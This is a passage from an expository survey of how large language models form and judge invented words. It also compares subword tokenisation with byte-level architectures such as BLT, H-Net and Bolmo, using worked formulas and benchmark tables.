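Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, could make this check because the training text of GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model they used, is public (the Pile). In Hofmann's earlier work on "superbizarre", BERT classified real derived words. In the 2025 study, GPT-J had to form new ones by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to invented adjectives to make nouns.

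The choice between "-ity" and "-ness" depends on how the adjective ends. After "-ish" it is always "-ness" ("selfishness"), and after "-able" it is usually "-ity" ("availability"). Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two. A program generated 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, and neither the adjectives nor the two possible nouns occurred in the Pile. For each noun, Hofmann and colleagues multiplied the probabilities GPT-J gave to the noun's pieces, and counted the more probable noun as GPT-J's choice. They repeated this with 12 prompts.

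To test whether GPT-J follows rules or analogies, researchers trained two simpler models on the real adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The rule model learns patterns such as "add '-ity' after '-able'" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogy model stores all the examples and chooses the ending whose examples are more similar overall to the new adjective. One version of each model counts every noun once (types), and the other counts every occurrence (tokens).

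The last four columns show how often each version made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Ending | Invented example | Real nouns in "-ity" / "-ness" | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
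| -ous | momogorous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four versions always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", so these two regular endings don't help tell the versions apart. After the variable endings, the token-based analogy model matched GPT-J best. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J generalises by analogy with stored words.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For "-ive", the token-based rule model was not significantly worse than the best-matching model. Among the type-based versions, the rule model matched GPT-J better than the analogy model did for both endings. Even the best version's predictions differed from GPT-J's on about three adjectives in ten.

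### How a rule and an analogy disagree about "pepulative"

The predictions differ for the invented adjective "pepulative". In the rule model, "-ity" is the most reliable ending after "-tive", so the model produces "pepulativity" whichever counting method it uses.

The analogy model adds up similarities instead. Its total for "-ness" is

S(-ness) = Σ_j n_j × sim(pepulative, w_j)

where the sum runs over all stored adjectives w_j that have a noun in "-ness". The number n_j is 1 if the model counts types, and the number of times the noun occurs if it counts tokens. The total for "-ity" works the same way, and the higher one wins.

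For the invented adjective "pepulative", counting types favours "-ity", because 88 adjectives in "-lative" have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 have one in "-ness". Counting tokens favours "-ness" because of similar adjectives such as "manipulative". "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" 26 times. The token-based analogy model weights both counts by the similarity of "manipulative" to "pepulative", so this adjective adds far more to the total for "-ness" than to the total for "-ity". The model therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

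The rule model can't give "manipulative" this extra weight, because it treats all adjectives in "-tive" the same way. But the type-based analogy model also predicts "-ity", so the example shows the effect of counting tokens as much as the effect of analogy.

Hofmann and colleagues also make an argument based on real words. If a rule produced every noun in "-ishness", it should not matter how often a particular noun had occurred. Yet for all ten adjective endings they examined, GPT-J preferred the noun from its training text more strongly when that noun had occurred over 100 times than when it had occurred at most 10 times. This is good evidence against a rule that works without any stored forms, but a network that had learned a rule and also remembered individual words would show the same effect.

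### Choices that people don't agree on either

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers of English to choose between the two nouns. This table shows how often the models agreed with the majority:

| Model | -able | -ish | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy, types | 100% | 100% | 76% | 64% |
| Rules, types | 100% | 100% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-J | 89% | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 100% | 44% | 40% |

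The type-based analogy model did best, and both large models did worse than the simple ones after the variable endings. The researchers argue that this is because people count how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J and GPT-4 are influenced by how often individual words occur.

For "-ive" and "-ous", though, human answers were a weak standard because participants barely agreed with each other. The supplement to the preprint, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), reports their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.90 for "-ish" and 0.59 for "-able", but only 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". Eleven people judged each adjective, so a vote of six to five was enough to make one noun "correct". The supplement also shows that the token-based analogy model matched 80% of GPT-4's choices after "-ous"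 but only 50% after "-ive", which is no better than chance. The evidence for analogy is therefore much weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-J.

The study does not show what part tokenisation played, because Hofmann and colleagues did not vary how GPT-J's tokeniser splits the words. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found, mostly in small English models, that a string gets significantly more probability when it has its own vocabulary entry than when the tokeniser splits it. If one of the two nouns contains longer familiar pieces than the other, that might decide a close choice between them.

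### Chains of endings in Turkish and Finnish

Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) set models a larger task than choosing between two endings. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, they gave models a root and a shuffled list of affixes and asked for the complete word. For example, from "ev" (house) and "-den, -ler, -imiz", the model should build the Turkish word "evlerimizden" (from our houses). The Turkish test has 1,049 words with one to seven affixes, and the Finnish words have up to six.

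In a second version, an invented root replaced the real one, and the prompt gave the real root as its definition. Each invented root takes the same affix forms as the original, so only the familiarity of the root changes. In a separate task, the models saw the same affixes in correct and incorrect orders and had to say which words were valid. The strictest score, coherence, counts only the sets in which the model judged every word correctly.

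GPT-4 did best of the models tested, and the others barely beat a random ordering when they had to build words. These are the percentage points by which GPT-4 fell short of native speakers:

| Language | Building words, real roots | Building words, invented roots | Judging words, real roots | Judging words, invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 43 | 51 | 19 | 47 |
| Finnish | 41 | 49 | 9 | 25 |

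GPT-4's score for building words dropped by about 10 points when the root was invented, while people's scores dropped by 3 points in Turkish and 2 in Finnish. But most of the gap between GPT-4 and people was already there with real roots, so the unfamiliar root was not GPT-4's main problem in this task. It mattered much more when the task was judging words. The human scores come from only two speakers per language, who worked on samples of 60 or 70 words, but these small numbers can't explain differences of 40 points.

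The main problem was the number of affixes. GPT-4's accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest Turkish words, whether the root was real or invented, while people did about as well on long words as on short ones. The number of possible orders rises from 6 for three affixes to 5,040 for seven. When Ismayilzada and colleagues listed the affixes in the correct order, scores rose by up to 20 points, so finding the order was a large part of the difficulty.

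GPT-4 also made different mistakes with the two kinds of root. With invented roots, 79% of the wrong answers the researchers examined were ungrammatical. With real roots, only 31% were ungrammatical, but 67% contained affixes that were not on the list. GPT-4 often wrote an existing word with the right root instead of the requested word. A familiar root can therefore hide a failure to combine the parts, because the model can produce an existing word instead.

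### What has changed since 2023

In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) ran the first tests of ChatGPT on invented words, in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. ChatGPT did far worse than programs built for inflection, particularly in English. The researchers called claims of human-like language skills "premature and misleading".

Three years later, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, found no such gap. They asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. Five of the models (ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) together did about as well as people in Spanish, Catalan and Greek, and better in English, where people scored 85%. Four of these models got every Spanish plural right.

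Better models are only part of the reason, since one of the five was ChatGPT-3.5, which Weissweiler and colleagues had already tested. The new test was also easier. It required only one regular ending, and the nouns were real words with a different first consonant, such as "bocket" and "rospital", so a model could copy the plural of "pocket" or "hospital" and change one letter. Strict scoring also lowered people's results. Typing errors counted as wrong, and so did answers like "yes" from participants who had misunderstood the question. "Sungi" as the plural of "sungus" was also marked wrong, although Berko would probably have accepted it from adults.

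The sixth model, BERT, failed almost completely, giving answers such as "tree" for the plural of "watellite". BERT can't easily produce a word made of several subword pieces, so this failure is weak evidence about its knowledge of plurals.

Arabic roots are a harder test than plurals, and the results depend on the model. In a test by Alakeel and colleagues, GPT-4o did as well with invented roots as with real ones, but ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, fell from 67% with real roots to 20% with invented ones. ALLaM sometimes replaced the invented word with a similar real one, such as "naafi'" (useful) instead of "nifaagh".

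Newer models still make mistakes with complicated forms. *YallaMorph* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini have trouble with Arabic words that carry attached elements, and with combinations of grammatical features that are rare in, or absent from, a 10-million-word collection. These combinations are unusual, but the roots are not invented, and GPT-5.4 may well have seen some of the combinations in its much larger training text. Results since 2023 show models succeeding with single regular endings, and the best models succeeding with Arabic patterns, where early tests found failures. None of these results repeats the test with long chains of Turkish and Finnish affixes.

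### Are the pieces to blame?

GPT-4's tokeniser mostly splits Turkish words without regard to their morphemes, which could explain the model's errors with long words. To test this, Ismayilzada and colleagues replaced the affixes in the prompt with the pieces that the tokeniser produces from the finished word. Accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that tokenisation may not be the underlying problem. But they changed only the list in the prompt, and only for real roots. GPT-4 still used the same tokeniser for all input and output, so the experiment can't show how the model would perform with a different one.

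Alakeel and colleagues found no consistent link across their seven models between matching morphemes and producing correct forms, but they warn that correlation can't establish causes.

Access to characters does not guarantee human-like results either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes models that learned to inflect Spanish verbs from their characters. The test used 15 invented verbs whose stems change their last consonant, as in "bus-" and "but-". In an earlier experiment, 107 native speakers had seen two forms of each verb and produced a third. The models learned an irregular pattern of real Spanish verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs as people did. Since these were inflection models, not large language models, the result shows only that removing subwords is not enough by itself.

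A different kind of experiment changes the vector of a piece directly. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant, so a model has to know how the next word begins. If that word is a single vocabulary entry, its letters are not visible to the model. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a wug test for this case. The researchers found a direction d in the space of embeddings that separates words that take "an" from words that take "a". For an invented word with vector z, they removed the part of z along d and put back a chosen amount α:

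z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd

They then had the model translate a Chinese sentence about seeing this word into English. On average over 500 invented vectors, changing α alone strongly shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all three models tested. Because only the vector changed, it must have caused the shift. The embedding of a piece can therefore contain information about its sound, and the models use that information to choose a grammatical form. This lets them get some forms right without seeing the letters.

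### The right ending without a meaning

None of these tests shows that a model understands the word it has formed. "Pepulativeness" is a well-formed noun, but it has no meaning because "pepulative" has none. Ismayilzada and colleagues defined their invented roots but scored only the form of the answer.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested meaning instead. Italian speakers and five language models judged which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. For "alcolismo" (alcoholism), the options were "enfi" and "mavinchi". In a second experiment, the word to match was invented and the two options were real. There is no correct answer, so the score is how often a model's choice matched an individual person's, and chance is 50%.

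With two invented options, the models agreed with people in 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, and only one result was significantly above chance. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for only 32% of the items, compared with 25% expected by chance. With two real options, GPT-4o did best, at 60%. A much simpler model, fastText, which builds a word's vector from its overlapping letter strings, reached 66% in the first experiment and 58% in the second.

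People's answers were on average about as divided as a 71–29 split, so even a model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with only about seven in ten of them. The comparison also favours fastText, because the answer options were chosen using its similarity scores. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the plural test, where models from the same family as GPT-4o formed new plurals about as well as people did.

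Chen and colleagues suggest tokenisation and gaps in the training data as possible reasons, but they did not vary either. GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian suffix for small things, but it cuts "silargloipe" into four meaningless pieces. Like the lists of neighbours for "Noahshire" and "phding", their test measures vague associations, not whether a model can identify how a suffix changes a meaning it has been given.

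### Learning a word from the prompt

A user can also explain a new word to a large model by giving a definition or example in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but attention lets it use that explanation whenever the word comes up again. The example sentences in LongTail-Swap helped with the rarest words in this way.

GPT-4 built fewer correct words from invented Turkish and Finnish roots than from real ones, even though it was given a definition of every invented root and five worked examples. The definitions supplied the roots' meanings, but the model had not been trained on those strings with endings attached.

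*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 had to learn form and meaning together. The prompt listed words of an invented language with their meanings, then gave a meaning and asked the model for the word. Some of these meanings were on the list, which tested memory, and others were new.

How well a model can form words for new meanings depends on the language. If "mipka" means a circle moving up, "miplo" a circle moving down and "teska" a square moving up, then a square moving down should be "teslo". If the three words were instead "mipka", "roon" and "vesti", the fourth could not be inferred from them. The experiment compared languages with different amounts of such structure. New meanings had no official words, so the researchers measured whether GPT-3.5 gave similar words to similar meanings. The more regular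 the language was, the more systematic GPT-3.5's new words were, and the more they resembled those that people produced.

GPT-3.5 could therefore pick up a regular link between parts of words and parts of meanings from a list of examples, without further training. A small invented language is an easy case, though, because it has no established words like "manipulativeness" to bias the model towards a different form.

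## Byte-level models: doing without a fixed subword vocabulary

A large language model receives an invented word such as "pepulative" as a few subwords, and the input does not show which letters they contain. A byte-level model reads the letters directly. Its vocabulary is the 256 byte values from which byte-level BPE starts, plus a few special tokens, so no word is out of vocabulary. Because bytes are not merged into subwords, no tokeniser can split "superbizarre" after "superb".

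### Four times as many steps

Byte-level models have to process longer sequences. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *One Byte, One Token* that the tokeniser of Qwen3.8-27B averages 4.35 bytes per piece in English and 3.84 in Chinese, so a transformer that reads bytes has about four times as many positions to process. Attention compares pairs of positions, and 4.35 times as many positions make about 19 times as many pairs. More efficient forms of attention remove only part of the extra computation. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byte Latent Transformer* that other layers account for most of the computation in a large model, and these also run once per byte.

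CANINE (2021) reads characters and reduces computation by shortening the sequence with a small transformer and convolutions before a deeper network processes it. ByT5 (2021) is a minimally changed version of the multilingual subword model mT5 that reads every byte without shortening the sequence. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, ByT5 handled noisy text better and was competitive with a quarter of the data, but it needed a lot of computation.

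With a fixed computing budget, a plain byte model has to be smaller than a subword model trained on the same text. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) trained a subword transformer with 760 million parameters and a byte transformer with 210 million on the same text, with the same computation. The subword model reached 0.756 bits per byte and the byte model 0.859 (lower is better). Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off, with byte models predicting better than subword models of equal size but worse than those given equal training computation.

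### Patches that begin where prediction is hard

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) saves computation by grouping bytes into patches and running its large network only once per patch. A separate byte model with 100 million parameters decides where the patches begin. At each position i, it gives every possible next byte v a probability p(v), and BLT computes the entropy of these probabilities:

H_i = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

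Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give 1.5 bits, and four equally likely bytes give 2 bits. In the simplest version, a patch begins wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2 and these invented entropies, "the slenthem" has four patches:

| Byte | t | h | e | space | s | l | e | n | t | h | e | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
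| Patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The large network takes four steps instead of twelve, and three of them go to the unfamiliar word. The patches "lent" and "hem" have nothing to do with the instrument, but they should mislead the model less than "superb" does, because a patch has no stored vector of its own. BLT computes one from the bytes:

1. A small transformer, the local encoder, gives each byte a vector. Its input is the byte's embedding plus vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there.
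2. Attention combines the byte vectors in each patch into one patch vector.
3. The large transformer processes the patch vectors from left to right.
4. Another small transformer, the local decoder, uses the result to write the next bytes one at a time, until the entropy calls for a new patch.

### H-Net: learning where to cut

Hwang and colleagues' H-Net has a similar structure but learns its boundaries together with everything else. Its local encoder gives byte t a vector x_t, which two learned matrices turn into q_t = W_q x_t and k_t = W_k x_t. The boundary probability depends on the angle between neighbouring vectors:

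p_t = ½ × (1 − (q_t · k_{t−1}) / (‖q_t‖ ‖k_{t−1}‖))

The fraction is the cosine of that angle. A cosine of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.1, and a cosine of −0.6 gives 0.8. A new chunk begins wherever p_t is at least 0.5, and only the vectors at those positions go on to the main network.

Gradient descent can't train such a choice directly. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but a change in p_t from 0.80 to 0.81 leaves the boundary where it was, so the loss would not change either. H-Net therefore lets the probability affect the prediction as well. If z_j is the main network's output for chunk j and P_j is the probability of the boundary that began it, the decoder receives

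z̄_j = P_j z_j + (1 − P_j) z̄_{j−1}

With z_j = 2, z̄_{j−1} = 1 and P_j = 0.6, the result is 1.6. Raising P_j to 0.7 changes the result to 1.7. Training raises P_j if this change improves the prediction and lowers P_j if it makes the prediction worse. A boundary appears or disappears when these small changes push a probability across 0.5.

H-Net also multiplies the decoder's input at each byte by a confidence score for the boundary decision, which is p_t at a boundary and 1 − p_t elsewhere. It rounds this score to 1 when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, a technique called the straight-through estimator. Bytes without a boundary therefore also receive a training signal.

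Left to itself, the model might put a boundary at every byte or at hardly any. An extra term in the loss discourages this:

L_ratio = N/(N−1) × [(N−1)FG + (1−F)(1−G)]

F is the share of bytes that begin a chunk, G is the average boundary probability, and N is the intended chunk length. For N = 6, the term is 6 if every byte is a boundary, 1.2 if almost none is, and 1 if F and G are both 1/6. Hwang and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.03. When they removed the averaging of neighbouring chunks, the chunk lengths fluctuated severely and predictions became much worse.

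### The charCNN idea at both ends

Like Kim and colleagues' charCNN, BLT and H-Net use a small network to turn characters into vectors for a larger one. BLT's strings of three to eight bytes resemble the charCNN's filters, which covered one to seven characters. But the charCNN read one word at a time, while the new local encoders can also use the preceding text. The larger change is at the output, where the local decoders can write any word instead of choosing from a list. These decoders also train together with the large network, whereas Jozefowicz and colleagues attached their charLSTM to a frozen one.

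BLT still relies partly on stored vectors for strings. It looks them up in large tables, where a hash function assigns every possible string to an entry and several strings may share one. In a version with 1 billion parameters, tables of 400,000 entries for each string length lowered bits per byte from 0.850 to 0.826. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts the subword model Olmo 3 into a byte-level model that keeps the old subword embeddings. To each byte's embedding, the model adds that of the longest known subword that ends at that byte. Both models can still process any string, but they benefit from stored vectors for frequent ones.

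### Letters that a subword model can't see

A subword model receives vectors for pieces of words but not the letters in them, so it has to infer their spelling from other evidence, such as texts that spell words out. Itzhak and Levy found that embeddings contain part of this information, but it is harder for a model to use the information than to store it.

CUTE tests whether models can spell words, compare them and change their letters. Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a subword model of the Llama 3 design, each with 8 billion parameters, using equal amounts of computation. BLT averaged 54.1% on CUTE, and the subword model averaged 27.5%. On spelling words out, BLT scored 99.9% and the subword model 1.1%.

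That gap exaggerates how little subword models have learned. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, scored 0% at choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have failed to answer in the expected form, and the same may have happened in the spelling tests.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports this. They removed all the merged pieces from the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, kept the rest of the network, and trained it further on 4.77 gigabytes of text. Their model has no patches, so the whole network runs for every byte. These are the scores without a written reasoning stage, except where noted:

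| Task | Original, subwords | Converted, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 67.5% | 82.8% |
| Replace a letter | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| All of CUTE | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| All of CUTE, with reasoning | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Find a Chinese character with the same sound | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Count the strokes of a Chinese character | 63.0% | 47.0% |

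The subword model could spell every test word but often failed to change one letter in it. Reasoning nearly closed the gap, because the model can first write the word as separate letters and then edit those, but this takes hundreds or thousands of tokens per question. Some of the byte model's lead may come from further training that the original model did not receive, which included dictionaries of characters and words. Bolmo also beat its source model on such tests, but its training text included 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises.

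The last two rows show a loss. In the original model, nearly all Chinese characters reached the network as part of merged pieces, and the network could associate facts such as pronunciation with those pieces. The converted model has to associate these facts with sequences of three bytes, and the further training did not fully restore them. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) reports a similar split between models with 350 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same 10 billion bytes. After equal fine-tuning, the byte model was better at manipulating characters, the BPE model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the other tasks. In LongTail-Swap, too, character models were stronger on the grammar of rare words than on their meaning.

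### Misspellings and capitals

To test altered words, both Pagnoni and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues changed the text of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Each byte model had the same training text and computation as its subword baseline, and none of them had practised on altered text. The H-Net in this table applies its chunking twice, so that it groups chunks into larger chunks:

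| Change to the text | Subwords, 8B | BLT, 8B | Subwords, 1.3B | H-Net, 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| 10% of characters removed | 53.8% | 58.2% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Capitals at random | 55.3% | 65.7% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 45.6% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 31.1% |

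Byte models are clearly more robust on average, but H-Net's advantage comes mostly from text with altered capitalisation. When characters are missing, which is the change closest to an ordinary typing error, its lead is no larger than on unaltered text. BLT's lead grows from 1.5 points to 4.4, but it still loses more than 20 points when a tenth of the characters are removed. Training on more text also helps a subword model, as with Llama 3.1, which matched BLT's average of 64.3% on the altered versions.

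### Languages with little text

A subword vocabulary built mostly from English cuts other languages into small fragments. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore had their two 8-billion-parameter models translate between English and 27 languages. BLT's average BLEU was 14.0 into English, compared with 12.1 for the subword model, and 6.4 out of English, compared with 5.9:

| Language | Into English, subwords | Into English, BLT | From English, subwords | From English, BLT |
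|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Armenian | 1.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Thai | 17.9 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |

The gains are much larger for translating from a language than into it. A BLEU of 2.5 still means that hardly any of the Georgian output matches a human translation, and BLT was worse than the baseline at translating into Thai and Vietnamese. In Chinese, which has no spaces to guide a tokeniser, H-Net scored 66.3% on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, compared with 59.9% for the subword model trained on the same text.

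### The units that models choose

H-Net learns its own units, but they are mostly not morphemes. With one level of chunking, it puts most boundaries at spaces. With two, the lower level also cuts after the first few letters of a word, and the upper level joins words into groups like "the backbone" and "such as". Hwang and colleagues explain the cuts inside words by noting that the rest of a word is easy to predict once its beginning is known. BLT's patches are based on the same idea.

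Good cuts are also hard to make because a left-to-right model reading "flowerbed" can't identify "flower" as a separate part until it has read the "b", which comes after the natural place for the cut. Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. When it writes, its decoder marks the end of each patch. But Minixhofer and colleagues trained it to copy the boundaries of Olmo 3's tokeniser, so its patches aren't chosen freely either.

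Subword segmental models take a more thorough approach and consider every possible way to cut a word. Meyer and Buys (2025), in *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages*, built one with a transformer that reads characters. The probability of a text is the sum over all its cuts, which the model computes from left to right. If α_k is the total probability of the first k characters and α_0 = 1, then

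α_k = Σ_j α_{j−1} × p(c_j … c_k | c_1 … c_{j−1})

Here j runs over the possible starting points of the last piece, which can't extend beyond a word. With invented probabilities, the four ways to cut "ads" add up to 0.04:

| Cut | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| ads | 0.01 | 25% |
| ad, s | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 | 50% |
| a, ds | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 12.5% |
| a, d, s | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 12.5% |

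Training raises the total, and each cut influences the weights in proportion to its share of that total. Cuts that predict the text well therefore gain a larger share, and no single set of boundaries has to be chosen.

Meyer and Buys trained such models on English and two South African languages. The number of pieces per word settled early at 1.66 in Setswana, where many morphemes are written as separate words, and rose gradually to 3.05 in isiXhosa, where they are joined into long words. After fine-tuning on a task that turns facts into isiXhosa sentences, the model split names such as "Akeem Dent" into single letters, which suits words without morphemes. It scored 19.5 BLEU, against 13.2 for the best models with fixed units, which included a byte model. A model reading plain characters scored only 7.6, so character input alone doesn't explain the gain. Training took about ten times as long.

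The learned pieces agree only partly with morphemes. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, trained English models on the BabyLM texts. Their boundary F1 was well above the 11.6% for random cuts, but well below Morfessor's 42.9%. Their cuts included "play-ing" and "sand-box", but also "jumpi-ng" and "ki-tchen". The cut in "kitchen" is partly a result of the design, because no piece could be longer than five characters. With 100 million words of training text, the better of the two models averaged 53.7% on tests without fine-tuning, compared with 49.4% for the same design with a fixed tokeniser. Fine-tuning erased this lead. Meyer did not include a character model without learned cuts, so part of the gain may come from reading characters.

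*What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports a wider comparison across 18 languages. Boundary F1 scores for segmental models ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, while H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language. The segmental models matched morphemes better than BPE or WordPiece, but in many languages worse than Kudo's unigram method or Morfessor. In Tamil, the model split one example word correctly early in training but later split it differently, presumably because the new split predicted the text better.

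All these models had only 2 to 3 million parameters, so the H-Net results may not hold for larger versions. Some measurements are also hard to reconcile. Vemula and Krishnamurthy report H-Net chunks of 17 characters or more in languages with non-Latin scripts, but also about five chunks per word in Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam.

The study also used the segmental models' boundaries to prepare text for ordinary tokenisers, which lowered the perplexity of BERT-style models by 45% to 71%. This is weak evidence of better prediction, because perplexities are not directly comparable when models predict different pieces. Another tokeniser, SaGe, gave a nearly perfect perplexity in Hindi but only 70% accuracy in dependency parsing, against 88% for BPE. Preparing the text with the segmental models made little consistent difference on tasks such as parsing and named-entity recognition.

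### What the leading models use

Subwords remain the norm. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading large language models still relied on them, and *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls BPE the de facto standard. Qwen3.8, for example, uses byte-level BPE with a vocabulary of about 248,000 entries. Closed models are harder to check because their makers don't have to publish the tokeniser.

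Byte models have nevertheless come close to subword models of the same size. Pagnoni and colleagues report that BLT averaged 61.1% on seven general tests, against 60.0% for its subword baseline, although BLT used extra steps during testing. The two-level H-Net reached 0.715 bits per byte, against 0.730 for its baseline. Bolmo, with 7 billion parameters, nearly matched Olmo 3 after further training that used less than 1% of a typical training budget.

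The largest of these models is Zhang and colleagues' conversion of Qwen3.8-27B. Without reasoning, it showed no clear difference from the original on two mathematics tests, a programming test and a broad knowledge test. It lost 4.7 points on a Chinese exam and 4 to 6 on following instructions. On the same hardware, it generated Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed. With an added network that predicts several bytes ahead, it ran up to 3.3 times as fast, but the model and this network together did not fit on the single graphics card used for the comparison.
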